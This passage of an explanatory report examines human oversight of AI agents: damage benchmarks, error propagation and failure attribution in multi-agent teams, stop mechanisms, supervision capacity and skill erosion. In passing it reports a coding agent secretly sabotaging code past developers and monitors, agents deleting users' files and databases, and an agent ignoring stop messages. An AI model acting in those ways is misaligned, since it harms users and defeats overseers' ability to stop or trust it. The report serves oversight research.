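| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed the damage in 8; the other 3 awaited the user's review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user each time, without showing the damage | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
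| Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they used the same agent and model. A list of deleted files was enough for Claude to recognise most of the damage without being told to look for it. YoloFS also halved the number of interactions compared with Claude Code alone, though Codex needed just as few.

In the three remaining tasks, Claude saw the changes and considered them normal. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude thought was part of deploying the program. A user could still reject the change, but the test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether users would. People often miss errors when they review an agent's work, and a long list of changed files may be no easier to check than a trace.

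The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, and the damage always came from a misleading command. An agent that wrongly believes the user wants a folder deleted would expect to see that deletion in the list, so the list would not alert it to the mistake. This kind of mistake is common in the researchers' own collection, where the model chose the wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports. In those cases, the protection would come mainly from the user's final review.

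YoloFS runs on Linux, but the same design on Windows would have kept the Antigravity user's files in place until he accepted the deletion. It couldn't have reversed the PocketOS deletion because that happened on Railway's servers, although a rule protecting the file that contained the token might have kept the agent from reading it.

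## How is a mistake corrected when several agents share the work?

To correct a team of agents, someone has to find every agent that relied on the mistake as well as the one that made it. Cancelling the museum tickets, for example, wouldn't remove the wrong date from the messages the agents sent one another.

### How one agent's error becomes another's fact

Suppose again that the family wants Saturday the 14th and that the free slot on the museum's page is for the 21st. The error travels like this:

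1. The search agent misreads the page and reports a free slot on the 14th at 11:00.
2. The coordinator adds the slot to its working record and asks the calendar agent whether the family is free then.
3. The calendar agent checks the 14th and correctly answers yes.
4. The coordinator tells the payment agent to buy tickets for a slot that it now describes as found and checked.
5. The payment agent buys them, and the confirmation shows the 21st.

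By the fourth step, two agents seem to support the date, but only one of them has looked at the museum's page. The calendar agent's answer is correct, but it makes the plan look safer than it is. The family notices the problem at the payment agent, which followed the coordinator's instructions.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of an error from the steps that carry it forward and the final step where the failure shows. The source isn't always the agent that gathered the information, so assuming that a wrong answer began with a bad search can lead someone to blame the wrong agent. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings, so the team answered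 five instead of six.

*MASIF* (2026) examines mistakes in both successful and failed runs, and finds that later steps keep some from doing lasting harm but spread others. If the coordinator had compared the page with the family's request, the misreading would have stopped at that step.

### How people picture a team of agents

The family talks to the coordinator and may never see the other agents. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with multi-agent tools. One compared a coordinator and its agents to a business with a front office that serves the customer and a back office that works out of sight. The same person also compared the agents to the carpenters, plumbers and electricians who build a house, while other interviewees pictured a team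 of experts.

These comparisons help people understand how agents divide a task, but they could also lead people to think the agents do more checking than they do. A clerk in a real back office might wonder why the booking page shows a different date from the order, but a payment agent that receives only a date and a price has nothing to compare them with.

The interviewees described inaccuracies that passed from one agent to the next, agents stuck in repetitive loops, and behaviour that became harder to predict as the number of agents grew. They wanted to see how agents influenced one another, for example in a group chat or a diagram of the information flow, and some wanted checkpoints that users could set themselves. Technical users tended to ask for detailed control, while non-technical users preferred guided steps and predictable results.

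A product could serve both groups by showing only the coordinator at first and letting users open the messages behind any result. But 13 people at one company can't represent users in general, and these people also built such tools. The museum family probably knows much less about what happens behind the coordinator.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Researchers call the search for an error's source "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test for it using Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the decisive error in each failure and the agent that made it.

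A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the museum case, it is the search agent's misreading. The decisive mistake is where the failure began, but that may not be the best place for a safeguard. The payment agent did nothing wrong here, yet a date check just before payment would also catch errors by the coordinator.

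The experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. They sometimes had to visit the websites to check whether information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. Even so, they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Automated methods have improved a great deal since then, as the table shows. In some of the newer tests, researchers planted the errors themselves.

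| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, 126 failures of automatically designed teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, 58 failures of a hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| DeFA, 2026 | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, 2026 | 300 runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

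DeFA maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces each problem's source and effects. A language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In the film rankings case, this pointed to the agent that made the comparison.

Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. DeFA came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of the Who&When failures. That margin is wide for the 126 runs by automatically designed teams, which average fewer than nine steps, because three steps either way can cover most of a run.

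A newer method may be more accurate. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents backwards, so the model reads mainly the connected steps. It found the exact step more often than ten other methods, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than the most accurate of them. DeFA wasn't among the ten, so it's unclear which of the two is better.

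The planted errors come from a larger dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the labels more certain but seems to make the errors easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave a model the whole record and asked which step contained the error, it found 69.7% of the planted errors and 17.9% of those in the original Who&When.

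*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Its method learns from labelled failures which words and phrases tend to mark the faulty step. It located 90.9% of planted errors but only 27.1% of errors in 218 natural failures. Planted errors may stand out from the surrounding text, and the experts' labels for natural failures depend partly on judgement.

A tool that finds the exact step about half the time can help a developer choose where to start reading, but the developer shouldn't rely on it alone to choose which step to change. Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. All these methods require someone to know already that a run has failed, so they wouldn't alert the family to the wrong date.

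### Three ways to correct the team

Suppose the parent spots the wrong date after the payment agent has put the tickets in the online basket but before it pays. The parent could correct the team in three ways.

| Correction | What it costs | What may remain inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the coordinator that the slot is for the 21st | One message, and the steps the coordinator repeats | An agent that the coordinator doesn't update may still use the old date |
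| Edit the faulty message and rerun from there | Finding the message, and repeating every later step | The basket still holds the wrong tickets |
| Restart everything | Repeating every step, including the correct ones | The basket still holds the wrong tickets, and the search agent may misread the page again |

Telling the coordinator takes the least effort, but the coordinator has to turn one sentence into several instructions. It must withdraw the purchase, discard the calendar result and send the search agent back to the page. A partial correction could cause a new error. If the family decides to accept the 21st and the coordinator updates only the payment agent, that agent will buy tickets for a day nobody has checked on the calendar.

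Rerunning from the faulty message gives all the later agents the right information. This saves more work compared with a restart when the error comes later in the run. In a run of 70 messages, rerunning from the 60th repeats only 11. In the museum case the error comes near the beginning, so rerunning saves little beyond the plan and any answers the parent has already given.

A restart is the simplest option when nobody can find the source of the mistake. It clears the agents' working records but may not clear memory that the product keeps between tasks. The parent should empty the basket first, or the restarted agents may buy both sets of tickets.

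### Editing messages with AGDebugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for the second kind of correction. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the team processes each message. When the user edits an old message, the tool restores the agents' saved states from that point, sends the edited message and lets the agents continue. It keeps the earlier version of the run so the user can compare the two.

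The restored state is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the tool saves the page's address and the position on the page, but it can't recover the website's full state at the time. It also can't unsend an email.

The researchers tested AGDebugger with 14 people who had experience with language models. Six of them looked for errors in two failed runs, one with 71 messages and the other with 90. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about ten of them reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with the full tool and with a simpler version that couldn't reset the agents.

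The other eight people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one of the tasks. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an agent's instructions more specific, for example by telling it to sort a table before reading the first row. The other ten simplified the instructions or changed the plan. Two of the eight got the right answer.

This is a low success rate for people who already knew what had gone wrong, though the researchers had chosen tasks that the agents consistently failed. Some participants asked the browsing agent to visit three websites in one instruction, although it could handle only one action at a time. Others couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because one changed message in a long history can have no effect on a model's response, which may vary between runs anyway. Both successful participants had edited messages near the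 start of the run, but two cases are too few to show that early edits work better.

Participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness. They valued it because it helped them learn how the agents behaved, which a developer needs more than a parent does. The study didn't compare editing with restarting or telling the coordinator about the mistake, so it can't show which correction works best.

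The tool also delivers an edited message as though the original agent had written it. If the parent changed the search agent's date this way, the other agents would have no sign that a person had supplied the new date. A product for ordinary users should mark the change as the parent's, so that an agent that later finds a different date on the page can identify the conflict with the parent's correction.

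### What to do when an agent can't continue

A team can try several fallbacks before it involves a person. For the museum agents, they might run in this order:

1. The search agent retries if the page doesn't load, up to a fixed number of times.
2. A second agent opens the page and reads the date without seeing the search agent's answer.
3. If the two dates differ, the coordinator withdraws the slot, cancels the steps that relied on it and looks for another source, such as the museum's printed timetable.
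4. If that fails too, the coordinator pauses the purchase and hands the decision to the parent.

A retry suits temporary faults rather than misreadings. The second agent has to read the page itself, because if it read only the search agent's report, it could only confirm that the report sounds reasonable.

Returning the problem to the coordinator can start a loop in which the coordinator keeps assigning the same hopeless search. Such loops seem to be a common cause of failure. When Liao and colleagues removed loop detection from their method, its exact-step accuracy on automatically designed teams fell from 50% to 33%. The coordinator therefore needs a limit on attempts, after which it must change its approach or hand the problem over.

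Every fallback also needs a trigger. The museum search produces no error message, so the product should require the second reading before any nonrefundable purchase.

### What a handoff should carry

A person who takes over needs more than the agents' messages. The two runs in the AGDebugger study each contained more than 6,000 words, which is too much to read when the person has to act quickly, such as when a museum slot is selling out.

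*Dittany* (2026) describes software that repairs part of a multi-agent run. For each condition the run hasn't met, the software identifies the results still needed, the accepted inputs available, and the unfinished work that must receive the repaired result. A person making the repair needs much the same information, plus a list of what the agents have already changed outside the system.

| What to include | What the parent would see |
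|---|---|
| The unmet condition | No confirmed slot for Saturday the 14th |
| What the agents have settled | The family is free on the 14th, according to the calendar |
| What is in doubt, with evidence | One agent read the 14th and another the 21st, with a picture of the page |
| What has already changed | Tickets for the 21st are in the basket, and nobody has paid |
| What is waiting | The payment agent will continue with the slot the parent chooses |
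| The decision needed | Find another slot, accept the 21st or stop |

The list of waiting work is easy to forget, but without it the parent might choose a new slot on the museum's website while the payment agent still held the old one. The parent's answer also has to reach every agent that used the disputed date. If the family accepted the 21st, for example, the calendar agent would need to check that day.

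### Stopping every agent

A stop sent to the coordinator protects the family only if it also reaches the payment agent. The software should stop the coordinator from assigning work, halt each sub-agent and any program it has started, and discard undelivered messages. It should also reject late results, because a delayed reply from the search agent could restart the work. It should then show the parent each agent's last action.

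In the framework behind AGDebugger, all messages pass through one queue. The user can pause the queue or send a message to all the agents at once. But pausing the queue wouldn't necessarily stop an action that an agent has already started, such as a purchase.

Another solution is to put a single gate between the team of agents and whatever it can affect. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one used when agents ran an X-ray instrument at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The programs that took measurements, analysed them and chose the next position ran separately, so stopping the lead agent might not have stopped them. However, the team could control the instrument only through a bridge program. Closing it cut off the whole team at once, while the scientist could still use the ordinary controls.

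For the museum agents, the equivalent would be a payment service that the parent can switch off. Switching it off would block new purchases by any agent but couldn't recall a payment already sent.

### Who caught the errors in the X-ray experiments

Luthra and colleagues also kept every message between the scientist and the agents, so their study records in unusual detail how a mixed team corrects itself. One scientist worked with a lead agent and four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed data, chose measurements and wrote reports. Over three sessions, the team spent more than 50 active hours mapping samples of tiny crystals.

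Afterwards, a language model went through the transcripts and identified 392 corrections. The table combines the three sessions.

| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught it themselves | Scientist caught it | Lead agent caught it | A different specialist caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | – | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 66 | 14 |
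| No identified message | 36 | – | 2 | 8 | 26 |

The scientist caught 57 of the errors, or about 15%, but made only one fix, which concerned the bridge program. In 146 cases, only a mistaken belief had to be corrected. When an agent's error needed a fix and the transcript recorded one, the same agent made it about three-quarters of the time. The scientist therefore acted much like a listener who asks "Who?" and lets the speaker make the correction.

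These figures don't measure how good anyone was at noticing errors, because they leave out the errors that everyone missed. Some of the agents' apparent self-corrections may have followed a hint from someone else. The labels are reasonably reliable. Two models from another company confirmed 84% and 79% of the corrections in full, including who did what, and a human checker confirmed 18 of 21. But the study covers one expert at one instrument, and most people who supervise agents know less about the task than this scientist did.

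The scientist often caught mistakes by looking at results. In one case, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the setting had no effect, since the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. A specialist then found and corrected the fault in the program. A parent makes the same kind of check by opening the museum's confirmation instead of relying on the words "tickets booked".

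The agents also corrected the scientist, who once gave them the wrong data folder and another time gave them a value off by a factor of ten. They caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, which they could not have done if they had assumed everything the scientist wrote was correct.

The lead agent needed correcting too, especially in the second session, when it had a smaller working memory and the software condensed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in each other session. Specialists caught 59% of its errors in that session and 25% to 30% in the others. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the condensing may explain the difference, since the specialists often corrected what the lead had written about their own programs. A coordinator can therefore know less about a step than the agent that carried it out, and these corrections would be lost if sub-agents could only take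 orders.

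## How many agents can one person supervise?

Many developers now run several agents at once on separate tasks. Each agent works alone for a while, then needs somebody to answer a question, check a result or fix a mistake. How many agents one person can handle depends on how long each agent works between interventions and how long each intervention takes.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Let NT be the time a robot works acceptably while the person ignores it, and IT the time each intervention takes. The robot then takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

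fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 12 minutes between interventions, and each intervention takes 3 minutes. Each agent then requires 3 minutes of attention out of every 15, so one person can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 such agents in turn. If the person also needs a minute at each visit to remember what the agent was doing, interaction time (IT) rises to 4 minutes and fan-out falls to 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents.

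This is an upper limit because it assumes that the person never gets a break and that the agents need help at evenly spaced times. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier research showing that people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the person in the example to three agents, or two if they need the extra minute.

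The "+ 1" also depends on whether the robot keeps working during an intervention. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood define O as the share of the intervention during which the robot is working, so fan-out becomes NT / IT + O. O is 1 for a car, which keeps moving while the driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot, which does nothing while someone sets it up. A coding agent that stops to wait for an answer is closer to the factory robot. The person in the first example can still keep five sessions open, but on average only four agents are working.

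### Tests with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze for targets. In each test, eight people competed for prizes, and each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
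|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles it can detect | 5.11 | 9.09 |

People used the same controls for all three robots, so the effort of each intervention should have been about the same, and the estimates agreed. However, Olsen and Wood calculated that effort from the formula itself, so the test shows that the formula is consistent but doesn't measure anyone's attention directly. Fan-out for the planning robot fell from 5.11 to 3.97 when people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

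The researchers first tried to measure neglect time (NT) by letting robots run unsupervised. This overestimated NT because, in practice, people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A developer who doesn't trust an agent will likewise check on it more often than necessary.

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include WT, the time a machine waits for help because the person is busy elsewhere or hasn't noticed the problem:

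fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With an average wait of two minutes, the person who needs four minutes per intervention can handle only 12/6 + 1 = 3 agents.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue for the person's attention, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed a problem. Including these waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

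More help from the software did not always make people more effective. When one version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Even in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, estimated capacity fell by 36%.

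Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the person was doing nothing else, though the person may have spent some of that time thinking silently.

### Why software agents don't fit the formula well

The formula assumes that the machines are alike and do independent tasks. Coding agents often work on the same program, and one agent's change can break another's. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied developers at Microsoft who run several agents. Fourteen of the 16 people in their experiment had previously used agents that made overlapping or conflicting edits. A developer they interviewed found that reconciling such edits could take longer than doing the tasks one after another.

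The formula also assumes that someone can tell when a machine has stopped working well. A robot stuck behind a rock has visibly stopped, but a search agent that has misread a date keeps running. If NT measures only how long an agent runs without asking for help, it will include time spent building on a mistake, and fan-out will look higher than it is.

Cummings and Mitchell treat waiting as a loss of capacity because a waiting drone can fly into danger. A coding agent that has finished its task and is waiting for review usually just delays the work, so their 36% to 67% reductions in capacity shouldn't be applied directly to software agents. But if an agent keeps acting after an error, a delay in noticing the error could be as serious as it was for the drones.

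Finally, interaction time (IT) changes as a person adds agents. Olsen and Wood expected it to rise because the person has more agents to check and more unfamiliar situations to return to.

### Where the load comes from

Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling its situation, solving its problem, and giving the command. They found that giving the command was a minor part of the intervention when people controlled several robots.

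Developers describe much the same work. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, most often three at a time. These developers watched for activity icons to stop moving, checked logs, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for their answer. Many spread the sessions across several windows or monitors to see them all at a glance, but the smaller windows made details easier to miss.

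Switching between agents also means rebuilding context. One developer could neither remember nor find an instruction given to an agent in another window. Seven of the 14 developers kept written notes for this reason. Of the 16 developers in the later experiment, 15 had previously had trouble working out why an agent made its decisions.

A person who tried to read everything would fall behind even one agent running continuously, let alone three. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about five per second.

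Decisions can also feel urgent when other agents are waiting. Developers began running agents in parallel to avoid sitting idle, and one said that missing an agent's question wasted the agent's time. Another, who ran five or six agents at once, was almost always answering or redirecting one of them. Developers could previously use the idle time to think about the work or take a break, so filling it can make the day more productive but also more tiring.

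Most people still seem to run few agents at once. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* (jellyfishresearch) reports that 84% of the users in one software vendor's data ran only one or two agents at a time. People with several agents spent 80% of their time with just one of them. They may have reached the limit of their attention, or their other agents may have needed little help.

### Measured effects on workload

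A person can reduce the load by giving broader commands. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people herded 25 simulated animals into a pen in virtual reality. They steered a robot sheepdog with either a joystick or buttons for commands such as "drive" and "stop". When they used the buttons, the robot planned its own path.

People herded about 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. Their average NASA-TLX workload was 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick, on a 21-point scale rather than the usual 100-point one. Ten of the 24 people still preferred the joystick, and one said they liked to have control at all times.

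The experiment compares two ways of directing one helper, so it doesn't measure the load of supervising several. It is more relevant to systems in which a coordinator passes a person's instructions to sub-agents. But the shepherd could see every animal, while the user of a coordinator may not see what the sub-agents are doing.

Long and colleagues came closer to measuring the load from several agents. They had 16 developers work on two small programs, each with six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The developers used an ordinary coding assistant for both, with ParallelPilot added for one. ParallelPilot shows which tasks depend on each other, keeps a summary of each session, and flags agents that need attention.

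| Measure | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help, out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting the agents, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. ParallelPilot made it easier to see which agent needed help, but people didn't feel much more capable of giving it. In the formula's terms, ParallelPilot probably reduced waiting, checking and recalling more than problem-solving.

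The results also leave out much of the work of supervision, because participants didn't have to review the code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers confirmed that each completed task had produced the expected change, but a developer would want a much more thorough check before releasing it. Participants worked for 20 minutes at a time, so the study can't show how tired they would be after a day. It also didn't compare supervising one agent with supervising several, and no other study here isolates the effect of adding agents.

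### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

Anthropic's employees use agents far more than most people, so their experience may be an early sign of how heavy use changes a workday. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

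In response, employees do more "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions, but doesn't say over what period. It separately reports that the code changes engineers submitted increased fivefold over six months.

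The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't mean that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. Some of the increase may also be worthwhile, since a monitoring tool that takes a day to build can save time for months. The ratio of six to one compares total hours, so it doesn't show that a typical employee supervises six agents at once. Some agents can work while their users are in meetings or asleep.

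Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, someone with ten open sessions would have only two agents working on average. An agent may wait because its user is overloaded or because the user is away, so the number alone doesn't measure overload. But it suggests that many of these employees would gain little from opening another session.

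### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* is about people who operate automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and handle everything else. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, often quickly. These are the hardest interventions, but automation gives operators less practice at them, so their skills fade. An operator who has only been watching also may not know how the problem developed.

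Watching is difficult in itself. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising one reliable agent may be similarly monotonous, because most of what it does is right.

Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose awareness of a situation when they are bored from having too little to do, or when they have too many competing demands. Giving a bored supervisor more agents may therefore help them stay alert, until there are too many to handle. Even someone who cares only about catching errors might do best supervising more than one agent.

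In a more recent study cited by Long and colleagues, more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that secretly sabotaged their code, and 94% didn't notice the sabotage. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Most of the failures involved very little code review. The study shows that people can supervise an agent poorly, but not whether months of supervising made them worse at it.

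### Does supervising agents erode skill?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes a person's ability to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and that current products speed up the process. A user has to pursue their own goal while checking each action, following a long plan and anticipating harm. Agents produce more than the user can read, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. Meanwhile, the user does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

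They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries. Those summaries would make careful review even less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but they present no measurements of it in a working product.

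The position paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many studies have found that people rely too much on automated advice and miss its errors. There is much less evidence of lasting skill loss in people who supervise agents. It includes developers' accounts of their own experience and research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But a person's brain may be less active during an easier task even if they have lost no ability.

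To demonstrate skill loss, researchers would need to test how well people work without AI before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. They would also need to separate lost skill from changed habits, because a developer who skims an agent's code may still review it well when asked to.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, people fixed more of the hidden flaws in the second half of the session. People can therefore get better at supervising with practice, at least over a few hours. Both findings could be true if people learn how agents fail while forgetting how to do the work themselves.

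To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it.

### Proposed remedies

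Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, some for developers of agents and others for organisations that use them.

| Remedy | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | People may dislike it |
| Better-chosen decisions | Users review a finished unit of work as one batch | A large batch takes longer to read |
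| Monitoring the supervisor | The employer plants a known error to see whether the person catches it | It is a form of workplace surveillance |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | It takes time from other work |
| Scheduling | Supervisors take breaks and rotate between tasks | The next person has to rebuild the context |
| Role design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it | It doesn't suit people who use agents for their own tasks |

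The proposals draw on research in other settings, and the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents. The essay experiment by Su and colleagues raises some doubt about friction, because having to think first made people faster at finding errors but no more accurate.

Planted errors may be the most informative remedy because they measure whether supervision works. A team could measure its catch rate and reduce the number of agents per person if the rate fell. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and people may start looking specifically for the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could also use the results to judge staff, which would give people a reason to game the test.

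Regular practice is the most direct response to skill loss. It will also be the hardest to justify to a manager, since doing a task by hand looks wasteful when an agent could do it in minutes. Bainbridge anticipated this in 1983, suggesting that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Do better agents solve the problem?

The main argument against this pessimism is that better agents need less supervision. In Olsen and Wood's crowded maze, replacing the simplest robot with the planning robot raised fan-out from 1.46 to 5.11 without changing the controls. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. Anthropic's staff also intervened less often per session as Claude's success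 rate on their hardest tasks rose. If errors become rare enough, a supervisor's fading attention may matter less.

But fan-out may not rise as fast as the agents improve, because an agent that works longer produces more to check. Suppose an intervention takes one minute plus a sixth of the time the agent has been working. With NT = 12, this gives the original 3 minutes and a fan-out of 5. If a better agent works for an hour, the intervention takes 11 minutes and fan-out is about 6.5, compared with 21 if the intervention still took 3 minutes. Fan-out stays below 7 however long the agent works. To go beyond that, the person has to find a quicker way to check the work or leave more of it unchecked.

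Better agents can also reduce the number of uncaught errors, even if their supervisors become less attentive. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches half of those errors, so 5 get through per 100 tasks. If a better agent makes an error in 2% of tasks and its less attentive supervisor catches a tenth of those errors, 1.8 get through per 100 tasks.

The total number of undetected errors can still rise if the supervisor delegates more in response. Over 500 tasks instead of 100, the better agent makes 9 undetected errors, compared with 5 before. The supervisor has completed five times as much work, which may be worth four more mistakes if each is easy to fix. It may not be worth it if one of those mistakes deletes a customer database, because the supervisor will have had little recent practice in restoring one.

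## Does a person who can intervene have control, or only feel it?

A supervisor who misses most of an agent's errors may still have a stop button and feel in charge. "Control" can mean formal power, practical ability or a sense of control. Formal power is permission to intervene, which comes from a product's settings, an employer's rules or the law. Practical ability is being able to notice a problem, act on it and change the result in time. The sense of control is the feeling of directing what happens. The three often occur together, but each can exist without the other two.

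| What the person has | Example | Why the rest is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power only | Summer Yue telling OpenClaw from her phone to stop clearing her inbox | The messages didn't stop the agent, and she could see that they weren't working |
| Practical ability only | A teenager who sees the wrong date on the family's screen and could still press "Cancel" | The purchase is the parents' decision, and the teenager thinks it has already gone through |
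| Sense of control only | People with buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content | The buttons gave them no real influence |

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews earlier research that includes the button experiment. The illusory controls made people feel more in control and trust the system more.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI system's output doesn't by itself give a person control over what that output does. A parent who presses "Buy" on a basket that the museum agents have filled makes the final choice, but if the basket shows only "Saturday", the parent doesn't know which Saturday they are choosing.

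### How much control people want

People seem to care much more about having some control than about how much they have. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

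In a second study, with 816 people, 47% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 68% to 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People were also more willing to rely on another person's forecasts if they could adjust them, so the preference isn't specific to software.

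Having this control improved people's results because they used the model, which was more accurate than they were, not because their adjustments were good. In a third study, the researchers assigned 818 people a method for their first ten forecasts. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely, but were less satisfied with the process. People who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

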